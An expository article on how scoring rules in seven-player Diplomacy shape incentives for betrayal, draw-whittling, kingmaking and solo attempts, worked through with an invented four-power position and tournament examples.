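# Scoring rules in seven-player Diplomacy and the incentives they give language-model agents

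## How a game of Diplomacy ends and what a score has to settle

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about war and negotiation in Europe before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer recounts in *The Roots of Diplomacy* that he finished designing it in 1954. The major game companies rejected it, and in 1959 he paid for a first run of 500 sets himself. Each player controls one country, called a power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players draw their powers at random, but the game has no dice, so the result then depends on the orders they write and which other players they believe.

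AI researchers use Diplomacy as a test because every opponent is also a possible partner, and some now have language models play it. To compare players over many games, researchers need a score that gives each result a number. The rules of Diplomacy define who has won but don't assign these numbers, and many games end without a winner.

### The rules of play

The map has 34 supply centers, spaces that each support one army or fleet. Every power starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other twelve centers start without an owner, and once those are taken, a power can grow only by capturing centers from another power.

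Each game year, starting with 1901, has a spring turn and a fall turn. Before each turn, the players negotiate in whatever private groups they like. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows 30 minutes for this before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Every player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and they all reveal their orders simultaneously.

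All units are equally strong, so one unit alone cannot push out another, and two that try to enter the same empty space both stay where they were. A unit can, however, give up its own move to support another unit's attack or defense nearby, adding its strength to that unit's. If a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy with support from a French army in Gascony, an unsupported German army in Burgundy is outnumbered two to one and has to retreat. An Italian army in Gascony could have given the same support. A power with four or five units and up to five neighbors will make little progress without help from other powers, and it has to persuade them to give it.

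Players are free to break their promises. Calhamer, the game's designer, thought that enforcing alliances would end with players importing "the whole of contract law" into the game. Players can negotiate freely in private in the full-press version, but cannot send messages in the no-press version.

Supply centers change owner only once a year, after the fall turn. A power then gains every center its units occupy, and it keeps each one, even if left empty, until another power's unit occupies it at the end of a later fall. A unit that enters a center in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it. After the count, powers with more centers than units may build, and powers with fewer must disband units. Taking a center from another power can therefore change the difference in their unit counts by two. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) gave the example of a player who leads a neighbor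 five units to four, takes one of the neighbor's centers, and then leads six to three. Surprise attacks also tend to take their first centers in the fall because ownership is updated only then.

### Solos and draws

A power that owns at least 18 centers after a fall turn wins outright, which players call a solo. Calhamer's 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning* explains that 18 was chosen because 18 units facing 16 disunited ones can generally go on to conquer the whole board. He knew that critics had found positions where the losers could hold out, but he considered the point negligible. On this reading, a solo leaves no survivors, and a player with ten centers when another reaches 18 would only be the last to be eliminated.

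The only other ending in the 2008 rules is a draw by agreement, in which every player who still has pieces on the board shares equally, so a power with one center gets as much as a power with 16.

Some players objected to that equality. Calhamer defended it by pointing out that a draw needs agreement, so a large power that finds a small one undeserving can refuse for a few turns and try to destroy it. If the attempt fails, the small power must have a strong position, a protector, or attackers who cannot agree on who gets the territory. He also wanted the smallest powers to keep fighting, because when they give up, the leader may take their centers and win, and then the larger powers lose their draw as well.

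Calhamer believed that most positions players reach are draws with best play. The arithmetic of the leader's position helps explain why. A leader with n centers has n units and needs 18 − n more centers, so it has n/(18 − n) units for each center it still has to capture. Calhamer tabulated this ratio as 1 at nine centers, 2 at twelve, 3.5 at fourteen, and 8 at sixteen. The other players can calculate it too, and he advised them to unite in a last-ditch defense when the leader reaches about 14 centers. By then the map gives them some help, because the leader cannot bring all its units into the fight on a narrow front. Some defensive lines, which players call stalemate positions, hold against any number of attackers. To prevent a solo, such a line must protect at least 17 centers, since otherwise the leader can reach 18 elsewhere.

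Players who see the danger in time and can put aside their earlier quarrels can often hold the leader short of 18 centers. Hucknall, in *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, went further and argued that nobody should ever win if no player drops out or misses a deadline and everybody always plays for the best result still open to him. The argument depends heavily on that last condition, because a player who can no longer win and thinks second place is the best remaining result has no reason to join the defense.

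Calhamer had met this problem before he designed Diplomacy. When he and his friends played Hearts, a card game in which each player is on his own, he noticed that the game went best when everybody played against the current leader. Players who aimed for second place, or only wanted to protect their own score, spoiled it. Calhamer saw negotiation as a partial remedy because the others could at least try to persuade such a player to change course, and he considered any failure to do so part of the game.

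Calhamer also admitted that equal shares have a drawback. If a draw is worth a lot, three or four players may set out from the start to eliminate the rest and share the draw, but if it is worth little, players have little reason to unite against a leader. He called both outcomes anti-competitive, and in that essay he proposed no value for a draw that avoids them.

### Games that stop early

Many games stop before reaching either ending. Wizards of the Coast advised players to set aside about four hours, which is often too little. Calhamer said in 1975 that people playing face to face seldom reach a conclusion, while those playing by mail often play through to a win. Birsan's *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide* (2004) describes social games that run until midnight or the last train home, and tournaments that commonly end games after the game year 1907, 1909 or 1911.

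The 2008 rules don't cover games that run out of time. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the player with the most centers after an agreed number of turns or hours wins, and tied players share the victory. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated a game that reached its turn limit as a draw and divided the credit by a formula based on center counts. If the largest power has 14 centers when time runs out, it wins under the 2023 rules, but the game is a draw for Bakhtin and colleagues and unfinished under the 2008 rules. "Draw" is used here in the wide sense of any game that ends without a solo, whether the players agreed to stop or time ran out.

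Calhamer himself had some sympathy for the newer rule. In 1974 he wrote that he would prefer a victory standard of 12 or 16 units, or a win for the biggest power after a fixed time, except that players could too easily upset such a game by threatening to throw it to one country or another.

The rules leave more undecided when the results of several games have to be combined. Calhamer designed Diplomacy as a one-off event with everyone around a table, as a blogger points out in *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)* (2018). For a single game, it is usually enough to know who won. Over twenty games, someone has to decide whether one solo and nineteen defeats are better than twenty draws, whether a three-way draw is better than a five-way draw, and whether losing with ten centers is better than elimination in 1903.

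People who agree on how to rank the results of a game can still disagree about how much each result should be worth. *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, by a player who has judged tournaments, presents two simple formulas for scoring solos and draws. Both rank a solo first and smaller draws above larger ones. With seven players, a solo is worth twice as much as a two-way draw under one formula, but only a fifth more under the other. Tournament organizers have produced many rival scoring rules, some based on the size of the draw and others on supply centers. Birsan found almost no agreement among them, even at world championships.

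### Rules, score and goal

The scoring rule can change when a player turns on an ally, when he settles for a draw, and whom he helps when he cannot win.

Betrayal, which players call a stab, is an attack on a power with which one has an agreement or alliance. For example, Italy and Austria agree to leave Venice and Trieste empty, and Italy then marches into Trieste. A draw might occur when England, France and Turkey hold 15, 12 and 7 centers, none of them can advance, and all three vote to stop. Kingmaking is play by a power that cannot win but decides who does, as when Italy lets Turkey take its last two centers and go from 16 to the 18 needed to win.

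A kingmaker may have reasons other than spite. Calhamer described "suicide threats", in which a weak player threatens to help one power take all his own centers unless another gives him the assistance he wants. He also wrote that late in the game, the leader usually offers second place to whoever cooperates. The leader loses nothing by making this offer, and he can keep his promise and still win. Whether anyone accepts depends on whether they value second place.

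The rules of play, the score and a player's goal are easy to confuse. The rules determine which orders are legal and when the game ends. The score is a number someone assigns to the result. The goal is whatever a player is trying to achieve.

All three appear in a postal game that Calhamer reported, with the centers divided 17-11-6. The rules allowed the second player to give the leader one center, which would have ended the game in a solo win at 18-10-6. He would have gained from this under a score that gave credit for second place, but he refused because he wanted only a win or a draw. The third player was willing to consider second place but couldn't reach it, because attacking the second player would have let the leader win at once. The two fought the leader together and got a three-way draw.

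Tournament players' goals can also differ from what the scoring system rewards. Birsan advises players to decide in advance whether to pursue what the tournament rewards or follow their own style, and to watch for opponents who reject the scoring system or seem unaware of it. He thinks such opponents can be valuable partners in a short game, since they are less likely to turn on an ally over a small difference in strength. In *Tournament Scoring*, a blogger recalls a world champion who won the title without really understanding the scoring system. A language model can also play without understanding the scoring system if the researcher who computes the score has never told the model about it.

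### A position for comparing scores

An invented position helps show how scoring rules differ. Four of the seven powers survive: A has 14 centers, B has 10, C has 7 and D has 3. A has reached the size at which Calhamer told everyone else to unite, and needs four more centers for a solo. B and C are allies. All four powers could agree to a draw now, but B has three possible attacks to consider, and A has made C an offer.

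| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four accept the draw | 14 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B takes three centers from its ally C | 14 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| B eliminates D | 14 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| B takes three centers from the leader A | 11 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| C accepts A's offer, and A wins | 18 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Each row shows a final board, so this assumes the attacks work and nobody gets a turn to respond. These assumptions favor B, because in a real game an attack on C could open the defensive line and let A reach 18 centers, and capturing three centers in one fall turn would take some luck.

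B ends with 13 centers in all three of its attacks. The first is a betrayal, the second leaves fewer survivors to share the draw, and the third puts B in the lead. In the last row, B loses six centers, four to A and two to C. C betrays its ally, which makes A the winner and moves C from third place to second.

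## Solo-only and draw-size scoring

How much each result is worth determines which attack suits B and whether C should accept A's offer. Under the two simplest scoring rules, a power's center count does not affect scores unless it reaches 18.

Solo-only scoring gives a power 1 point if it ends the game with at least 18 centers and 0 otherwise. RoganJosh (2021), in *How often do games draw?*, a player discussion on webDiplomacy, called this the classical 1/0 system. He thought it could work for a tournament without time limits but not for a ranking. When games stop after a few years, solos are so rare that most players would score 0. Some AI researchers record solos alongside another score. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tuned a language model to play Diplomacy, reports both outright wins and a sum-of-squares score.

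Draw-size scoring also gives 1 for a solo and 0 to everyone who loses to one. In a draw, each of the k surviving powers gets 1/k and the eliminated powers get 0. *Tournament Scoring* credits the basic version to Calhamer, and a player who shares a four-way draw earns 0.25 "Calhamer points". *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) listed draw-size scoring as one of the two most common ways to score a draw. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for cooperation between language models, described its use on webDiplomacy, where players bet points on a game and the survivors of a draw split the pot evenly.

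Draw-size scores always add up to 1, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%, and one power can gain only if others lose. A three-way draw gives each participant 33.3%, more than twice the average, which helps explain why players are often willing to accept one. Under solo-only scoring, a draw gives everyone zero, so a player who draws every game scores the same as one who loses every game.

### What B gains from each attack

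Applying the draw-size formula to the invented position, where A, B, C and D start with 14, 10, 7 and 3 centers, gives these scores in percent:

| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four accept the draw | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B takes three centers from its ally C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B eliminates D | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| B takes three centers from the leader A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
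| C accepts A's offer, and A wins | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under solo-only scoring, the last row stays the same and every other entry becomes 0. If the game stopped there, B would have no reason to prefer any of its options. If the game continues, B should choose the move that most raises its chance of reaching 18 centers. Taking centers from A slows the power most likely to reach 18 first, while attacking C might let A win.

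Under draw-size scoring, B gains only by eliminating D. A and C gain as much as B without moving a unit, because the three survivors split D's 25%. All three therefore have an incentive to eliminate D, and who takes D's centers doesn't affect their shares of the draw. Players call this kind of elimination draw-whittling.

Eliminating one of k survivors raises each remaining survivor's share by 1/(k(k − 1)). That is 5 percentage points when a five-way draw becomes four-way, 8.3 from four to three, and 16.7 from three to two. The last step gives the largest gain, but it is hard to take safely because two powers with about 17 centers each are both one center away from winning. Birsan, in *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, recalled only one real two-way draw on a 17-17 stalemate line in 42 years of play. The realistic target is usually a three-way draw. A player in *Is the Diplomacy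 Map Unbalanced?* tabulated 295 high-stakes draw-size games, though he was unsure how accurate his data were. His percentages for the seven powers imply that about 24% of games ended in solos and that the rest averaged between three and four survivors.

Three allies who never attack one another and eliminate the other four powers get 33.3% each. A player who broke that alliance for a few centers would gain no points and might lose their place in the draw. A stab can raise the attacker's score if it eliminates the victim or if the captured centers give the attacker a real chance of a solo. B's attack on C does neither by itself, since C still has four centers and B is five short of the 18 needed for a solo.

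There is little evidence that eliminating small powers brings a player closer to winning. *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019) analyzed 179 full-press games from a site that used draw-size scoring and found no significant relationship between the number of eliminated powers and whether the game ended in a solo. The analysis used only final positions, so it doesn't show how a mid-game elimination affects anyone's chances. *The Endgame in Diplomacy* found that most games that ended in a win still had three or four players left. A leader may even want several small opponents to survive, because they find it harder to coordinate than one or two large ones.

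### How much risk a solo attempt can bear

Suppose A rejects the draw and tries to win, with probability p of success. If A fails, the game ends in a draw with A, B, C and D holding 10, 12, 8 and 4 centers.

Under solo-only scoring, A's expected score rises from 0 to p. Under draw-size scoring it rises from 25% to

p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75p.

Any p above zero justifies the attempt under both rules. If the attempt fails, A loses four centers and the lead, but neither rule counts either in the score. The only reason to hold back would be a better chance to attack later.

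This assumes that a failed attempt cannot let another power win. The attack may leave A's units out of position, and B, now the largest power, could go on to win. Let q be the probability that B wins this way. A's expected draw-size score is then p + (1 − p − q)/4, which is more than 25% only if 3p is greater than q. A 10% chance of winning is therefore worth taking as long as the chance of losing to B is below 30%. Solo-only scoring has no such limit because A gets 0 from either a draw or a defeat. A 1% chance of winning would be worth taking even if B won the other 99% of the time.

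For a draw with k survivors, the condition becomes (k − 1)p > q. A player in a five-way draw can accept a risk of defeat up to four times the chance of victory, but in a three-way draw only up to twice. Players therefore have more to protect as the draw gets smaller, and three allies who have eliminated everyone else have the most reason to accept the draw.

Organizers can move this threshold by changing the value of a draw. Birsan's *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* (2003) reports that ARMADA, a Colorado tournament, gave 104 points for a solo and 40 for a four-way draw, before small adjustments. At those values, a 10% chance of winning justifies only a 16% chance of losing. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), a player describes a rule by Thaddeus Black that halves the value of every draw. Under Black's rule, the same 10% chance of winning justifies up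 to a 70% chance of losing. The incentive to eliminate players barely changes, because a three-way draw is still worth a third more than a four-way draw.

Eliminating D is also risky. If A breaks through while B's units are attacking D, B's share falls from 25% to zero. Success would add only 8.3 points, so B needs to be more than 75% sure that A will not win. In a five-way draw, the threshold is 80%. RoganJosh explained the four-way case in terms of guesses between two equally likely moves. If the leader needs one correct guess to win, the others should leave the small power alone. If it needs two, they break even by attacking the small power, and if it needs three, they should attack. He thought most players did not realize how good the odds have to be.

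The leader, A, faces no such trade-off. A gets 33.3% if B eliminates D and 100% if the attempt goes wrong, so A should encourage the attempt. In one game from the same discussion, Turkey had reached 16 centers when it ran into a stalemate line in 1909. Its player wanted something better than a five-way draw, so he kept pulling his units further back, hoping the others would eliminate one of their own or attack him and open up the game. Russia's player refused on principle to help eliminate Germany. Turkey's player says moderators eventually made him vote for the draw.

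### Kingmaking and the threat to throw the game

A has offered C second place in return for help. Under solo-only scoring, C gets 0 from both the four-way draw and A's win. By accepting, C gives up only its own chance of reaching 18 centers, which is small for a power with seven and zero if the game is about to stop. C can then decide based on a grudge, a favor or a whim.

Birsan described playing this way in New York in the mid-1960s, when he belonged to what players called the Win Only school. (Calhamer used the name differently, for players who still wanted a draw when they could not win.) Once Birsan could not win, he often played against whoever had annoyed him most. If an opponent cared about keeping draws small, Birsan tried to make the draw as large as possible. Sometimes, as Austria, Italy or Turkey, he just tried to get a unit to Edinburgh, on the far side of the board.

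Under draw-size scoring, C drops from 25% to 0 if it accepts A's offer. Its nine centers and second place score nothing, so A has nothing to offer C to make up for the lost draw. This gives B, C and D a common reason to stop A, and RoganJosh considered this shared incentive the rule's main strength.

A power that expects the others to cut it out of the draw no longer has this reason. D gets 0 whether B eliminates it or A wins, so it can threaten to let A take its centers if B attacks. Players call this throwing the game. B would lose its 25% if D did it, so B has to take the threat seriously. The threat has much less force under solo-only scoring, where B would lose only whatever chance it had of winning outright.

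Whether B should believe D depends partly on the map. D has three centers and A needs four, so A would also have to take one from B or C. It might manage that if B has moved its units away from the line to attack D. Norman's *Scoring Draws* gives an example in which the threatening power has enough centers to make either rival the winner. England has 14 centers, Russia has 13, and Italy has 7 and cannot hold out against both. Italy can protect itself by promising to throw the game to whichever of them doesn't attack. Eliminating Italy would raise Russia's share from 33.3% to 50%, but Russia would need to be more than two-thirds sure that Italy couldn't carry out the threat.

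Timing weakens the threat. If there is any chance r that B will spare D, D expects r × 25% by waiting and 0 by throwing the game. A player who cares only about his draw-size score should therefore wait until elimination is certain. By then he may no longer have the units or centers to make A win, and even if he does, he scores 0 whether or not he carries out the threat.

But many players care about something other than their score. *Diplomacy and Game Theory* gives a standard order of preferences that ranks surviving someone else's win above elimination, although draw-size scoring gives 0 for both. A player with those preferences would rather help A in exchange for survival than let B eliminate him. Birsan found that many people who play for draws would also rather be eliminated in a game that someone wins than in one that ends in a draw without them.

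Birsan explained how a leader can use this. When the centers are split 15-10-3-3-2-1, the leader encourages the ten-center power to cut out its small allies, then warns those allies that the ten-center power plans to do so. The leader needs three more centers, so either of the three-center powers can make it the winner. Birsan recommended telling the allies that they would help to "beat" the traitor and avoiding the word "win". He thought the leader should promise survival only when he could deliver it.

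The Turkish game shows such a position from the other side. Germany's player said afterward that he had been fairly certain the others would eliminate him, and that a good number of players in his place would have thrown the game. He added that if he had been playing Russia, that danger would have stopped him from attacking Germany. RoganJosh had seen players throw games because they were sure they would be cut, when nobody was trying to cut them. The threat of throwing the game can therefore protect a small power even when it is unstated, but a player who wrongly expects to be cut can also destroy a draw that everyone wanted.

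Players disagree about whether negotiation makes whittling more or less dangerous. RoganJosh's motto was never to whittle in a no-press game, because the larger allies cannot coordinate well enough to keep the line closed while they attack. Germany's player thought whittling was riskier in full-press games, because the target can insist that its allies bring no more units near the line than they need. Both may be right, since messages help the attackers organize but also help the target see the attack coming and bargain.

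Reputation matters over a series of games. If a player regularly cuts out small allies, later allies may throw the game before he can do the same to them, and RoganJosh argued that this could lose him more than he gained in extra points. By the same reasoning, a player known to have thrown a game would be more believable when he threatened to do it again, even though he gained nothing from it at the time.

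### The argument over draw-size scoring

Defenders of draw-size scoring usually start with the 2008 Wizards of the Coast rules, which divide draws equally. A player in *Moderate scoring systems* argued that no score that divides draws unequally honors the object of the game.

A player called captainmeme accepted that the rules treat everyone in a draw equally, but pointed out in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* that this does not require a three-way draw to be worth more than a five-way draw. Awarding 100 points for a solo, 10 for any draw and 0 for a loss would fit the rules just as well. *Tournament Scoring* also proposes a single value for draws of every size. A single value removes the incentive to eliminate players from the draw but keeps the incentive to stop a leader. In the invented position, B would get the same score whether or not it eliminated D, while C would still lose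 points by letting A win.

The score for a draw has to be fairly low. Seven equally strong players who always play to a solo would each win one game in seven on average, which gives them 14.3 points out of 100 per game. If a draw gave each of them more than that, they would do better to agree to one before the first move. Captainmeme's 10 points are below this limit, but he admitted that a long-running ranking needs each game's scores to add up to a constant, because otherwise people could get ahead just by playing more games. He regarded 1/k as a necessary distortion of the rules for that purpose.

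The practical argument for draw-size scoring is that it gives players in weak positions a reason to keep playing. A blogger who writes as BrotherBored called players giving up mid-game the biggest problem in online Diplomacy. In *How often do games draw?*, he argued that scores based on center counts leave a crippled power almost nothing to play for, but under draw-size scoring a power with one center can still earn a full share of a draw. He had seen such players try harder as they became desperate. Another player replied that she played almost entirely in private games and could not remember anyone ruining one by losing interest, so the strength of the argument may depend on who is playing.

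The rule also gives A, B and C a reason to eliminate D, because they could then divide the share that D is fighting for. One player expected a France reduced to Portugal and Spain to survive into a draw, because it holds a key part of the stalemate line. Another replied that such a France rarely survives unless its opponents care more about fair play than points. The incentive to survive is most useful to small powers that the others need, and Calhamer would have said that such powers had earned their share.

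Norman objected to how draw-size scoring treated large powers. At the eighth World DipCon, he played in a 17-17 draw and then in a six-way draw that ended 17-6-4-3-2-2. The two leaders in the first game got 50% each, but France, with the same 17 centers in the second, got 16.7%. Norman didn't want to score by center count, because the five powers holding France back would then have had a reason to attack each other. He suggested dividing the score equally between alliances that could defend themselves, and then equally within each alliance. France would have received 50% and its five opponents 10% each. That seems fairer to France, but it would reward the other five players less for the common defense they had to organize.

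The most common objection is that draw-size scoring makes games dull. *Tournament Scoring* reports that players avoid risky strategies and rarely break alliances to try for a solo. In *Moderate scoring systems*, JECE (2022) complained that players are too often tempted to set up a stalemate line, or to agree to a draw before the line exists, when they could be trying to win.

Figures from webDiplomacy fit this complaint. In *How often do games draw?*, a player counted solos in 42.2% of 12,725 full-press games under draw-size scoring, compared with 63.5% of 27,084 games under an older rule that awarded points for each supply center. In games where each player bet more than 100 points, which may indicate more experienced players, the solo rates were 20.3% of 281 games under draw-size scoring and 60.6% of 406 under the older rule. Players were not randomly assigned to the rules, and the solo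 rate under the older rule fell from about 70% to about 50% over time, so the rule cannot explain the whole difference.

A high solo rate may also reflect weak resistance rather than better games. Another player recalled that under the older rule, a leader with 14 or 15 centers could easily win when the second power had ten or more, because the second player had little reason to resist. BrotherBored preferred draw-size scoring because he wanted to win against people who had every motive to stop him. Calhamer denied that a draw was inconclusive. Three players who share a draw in Diplomacy have finished ahead of four others, whereas the winners of three separate chess games have beaten only three.

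Some organizers have tried to make large draws less attractive to the leader. Burgess's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System* gives each player in a k-way draw 100/k points, minus the difference between that player's center count and that of the smallest power in the draw. In the invented position, A scores 14 points, B 18, C 21 and D 25. This gives A a strong reason to reject the draw, but it also puts D in more danger. If B eliminates D, B's score rises by 9.3 points and A's by 12.3, whereas each would rise by 8.3 without the subtraction.

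Ties are a more practical problem, since a tournament lasts only a few games and many of them end in similar draws. *Tournament Scoring* gives the example of three players who all finish on 100 points: one has a solo, another has two two-way draws, and the third has one two-way draw and two four-way draws. More games would usually separate them, but few tournaments have time for more. Dragonflight, one of the tournaments Birsan described in 2003, gave survivors equal shares of 60 points and broke ties with a fraction of a point, based on which countries a player had played and how strong the opponents were. More often, organizers break ties by center count. B may then have a reason to take three centers from C after all, even though B still gets 25% from the draw.

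## Scoring by supply-center count and by rank

Center-count scoring bases the score on supply centers instead of using them only to break ties. In its simplest form, each center is worth one point, so A, B, C and D score 14, 10, 7 and 3. Dividing by 34 gives their shares of the board as 41.2%, 29.4%, 20.6% and 8.8%.

The organizer must also decide whether a player who reaches 18 centers gets a solo bonus and whether the losers keep their center scores. The second choice determines whether a player who cannot win has any reason to stop one who can. With no bonus and no cancellation, a solo earns 52.9% of the points and everyone else still scores their share. *Tournament Scoring* gives the winner 100 points and the losers nothing. In *Scoring systems*, teccles (2020) proposed the same rule on webDiplomacy.

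### What a captured center is worth

The invented position gives these scores in percent, with A's win scored both ways:

| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four accept the draw | 41.2 | 29.4 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| B takes three centers from its ally C | 41.2 | 38.2 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| B eliminates D | 41.2 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 0 |
| B takes three centers from the leader A | 32.4 | 38.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
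| A wins with C's help, losers keep their scores | 52.9 | 11.8 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| A wins with C's help, losers' scores cancelled | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B gains 8.8 points from any of its three attacks, so the score gives it no reason to attack the leader rather than its ally C or the weakest power. It should attack whichever is easiest. That will often be C, because allies tend to leave their shared border lightly defended.

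Each center is worth 2.9 points, whether it is a power's fourth or its eleventh and whether the year is 1903 or 1908. A stab that takes a single center therefore raises a power's score at once, whereas under draw-size scoring it must eliminate someone or open the way to a solo to have any effect on the score. The stabbing power risks retaliation and loses the help its ally would have given later. If B expects its alliance with C to bring it two more centers than it could win alone, it should not stab C for one center but should for three. The alliance has less left to offer as the game nears its end, so C becomes less safe.

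teccles liked the fact that a player's score does not change when centers pass between two other powers. C gains 8.3 points under draw-size scoring when B eliminates D, but nothing here, so C has no reason to encourage it. Another player, Brumark, replied that this also removes a reason to pull back the leader. If B takes centers from A, then C and D gain nothing. Brumark also thought eight centers should be worth more to the largest power on the board than to one behind rivals with 15 and 11.

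Cancelling the losers' scores when someone wins can give B a reason to attack A instead of C. Suppose an attack on C takes three centers but opens the defensive line, and A then wins with probability r. B's expected center count is 13(1 − r), which is more than its current 10 only if r is below 3/13, or about 23%. For a one-center stab, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Taking centers from A carries less of this risk because it also leaves A further from the 18 needed to win. If the losers keep their scores, A's win lowers B's score only by the centers B loses.

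### The leader's gamble

Suppose again that A rejects the draw and tries for a solo, and that failure leaves A, B, C and D with 10, 12, 8 and 4 centers. With center-count scoring and no solo bonus, A gets 18 points for success and 10 for failure, against 14 for the draw. The attempt pays only if

18p + 10(1 − p) > 14, so p > (14 − 10)/(18 − 10) = 50%.

The four centers A might lose now count as much as the four it hopes to gain, so a leader playing for points would pass up many attempts that a player under draw-size scoring would make.

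If a solo win counts as all 34 centers, 34 replaces 18 in the calculation and the threshold falls to 4/24, or 16.7%. Seventeen centers earn half the points, so the eighteenth adds 50 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for each earlier center.

Many tournaments use a bonus instead. In his 2003 survey of North American events, Birsan reports that the WBC tournament in Maryland gave one point per center, 46 more for a win, and four more to each player in a four-way draw. A would score 18 points from the draw, 64 from a solo and 14 from a failed attempt, so trying for the solo would break even at an 8% chance of success. A solo was worth less at DixieCon, in North Carolina, where a player scored more from two three-way draws, with 11 centers in each, than from an 18-center win and an elimination.

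### Selling a win for centers

If the losers keep their scores, C should accept A's offer, because C's center count rises from seven to nine and its score from 20.6% to 26.5%. A gains centers too, and B loses the centers that both gain. B could try to make C a better offer, but it would have to give C centers of its own or help C capture some from A. A can offer more, since it needs only 18 centers and can leave C some of the others. D has three centers either way, so its score gives it no reason to join the defense. Players had noticed the same weak resistance to leaders under webDiplomacy's older points-per-center rule.

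With cancellation, the same deal cuts C's score from 20.6% to zero, and A has nothing to offer in compensation. B, C and D all lose points if A wins, but B loses 29.4 and D only 8.8, whereas under draw-size scoring each would lose 25. A small power that wants to punish someone can therefore throw the game and lose few points, while the second-largest power has the most to lose.

Tournament rules often fall between these two versions. Boston Massacre and KublaCon gave losers nothing when someone won, while the WBC and Victoria tournaments let them keep a point per center. Those points hardly mattered at Victoria, where C would have scored 67 from a four-way draw and nine from A's win. At the WBC, C would have scored 11 from the draw and nine from A's win, so it should still have refused A's offer. But if a fifth power had survived, the draw bonus would have dropped from four points to one.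 C would then have scored eight from the draw and done better by helping A.

Birsan warned of the same problem at DixieCon and GenCon. A player with many centers could score more by letting another player win than by forcing a draw with many survivors. At DixieCon, a player who finished second with 16 centers when someone else won alone scored 134 points, compared with 132.8 for a player with 11 centers in a five-way draw.

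teccles wondered why anyone would award points to players who lose. RoganJosh, the defender of draw-size scoring quoted earlier, answered that organizers need to separate players who are level after several games, and that these points are basically tiebreakers. The WBC example shows how a few such points can also change what a player should do during the game.

Even full cancellation doesn't remove every reason for kingmaking. *Tournament Scoring* points out that a player may give someone a victory to stop other players from scoring. If C lets A win, C loses 20.6 points and B loses 29.4, so C gains 8.8 points on B in the tournament standings. But C also falls much further behind A and loses ground to everyone at the other tables, so the move makes sense only if B is C's main rival and A is too far behind to matter.

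### Points for finishing first

Rank-based scoring systems also use center counts, but mainly to rank the players. Birsan calls these "Place" systems and says their key feature is having one more center than the next player.

The best-known examples belong to the C-Diplo family. Clouet and Jacques (2003), in *Lexique*, a French glossary of the game, credit C-Diplo to Bruno-André Giraudon, the 1995 world champion in face-to-face play, and trace it to his club, Club Loisir Dauphine. World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* lists several versions, including C-Diplo Argir, by Giraudon and Vincent Archer. The original, 100-point version works as follows, according to Harris, in *C-Diplo*:

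| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part | 1 |
| Each center owned at the end | 1 |
| Most centers | 38 |
| Second most | 14 |
| Third most | 7 |
| Solo | 100 in total, and 0 for everyone else |

Tied players split the bonuses for the places they occupy equally, so two players who tie for first get 26 points each. In a game without a solo, the scores add up to 100, with one point for each of the seven players, one for each of the 34 centers, and the rest from the three bonuses. The "C" in the name is the Roman numeral for 100.

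Birsan's player guide suggests testing a tournament's rules by imagining that you finish with seven centers in four different games. His four endings give the following scores:

| Your centers and the others' | Draw-size (%) | Center count (points) | C-Diplo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 | 14.3 | 7 | 46 |
| 7 against 10, 8 and 8 | 25 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 against 15 and 12 | 33.3 | 7 | 15 |
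| 7 against 18, 4, 3 and 2 | 0 | 7, or 0 with cancellation | 0 |

Draw-size scoring puts the first ending below the second and third because so many powers survived, but C-Diplo puts it far above both because seven centers were enough to lead.

In the invented position, C-Diplo gives these scores. The three powers eliminated earlier get one point each if nobody wins.

| What happens | A | B | C | D |
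|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four accept the draw | 53 | 25 | 15 | 4 |
| B takes three centers from its ally C | 53 | 28 | 12 | 4 |
| B eliminates D | 53 | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| B takes three centers from the leader A | 26 | 52 | 15 | 4 |
| C accepts A's offer, and A wins | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B gains three points by taking three centers from C or D, and 27 by taking them from A, mostly because B overtakes A. The first center taken from A leaves A ahead 13-11 and gains B one point. The second ties them at 12 and adds 13 points, and the third puts B ahead and adds 13 more.

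Harris gives the example of two allies who finish with 11 and 10 centers and score 50 and 25. The bonus for first place is 24 points larger than the bonus for second, while each center adds only one point. He also notes that a player can lead with six centers, if nobody else has more than five, and score 45. In a 17-17 tie, each player scores 44 under the point table, although Harris gives 39.

A's attempt at a solo is riskier than under center-count scoring with a 100% solo. A gets 53 points from the draw, 100 from a win, and 25 if the attempt fails and A drops to second behind B. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success, p, exceeds 28/75, or about 37%. If failure left A narrowly ahead with 11 centers, a chance of just over 6% would be enough, so most of the risk comes from losing the lead rather than from losing centers.

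An Irish version, set out in WorldDipCon's *BoruCon Scoring*, makes a leader even more cautious. It gives 40, 20, 10 and 5 points for the first four places and two points for each year survived, while a solo scores a flat 89. After eight years, A would score 71 from the draw and 47 after falling to second, so it would need a 57% chance of winning to justify trying for a solo.

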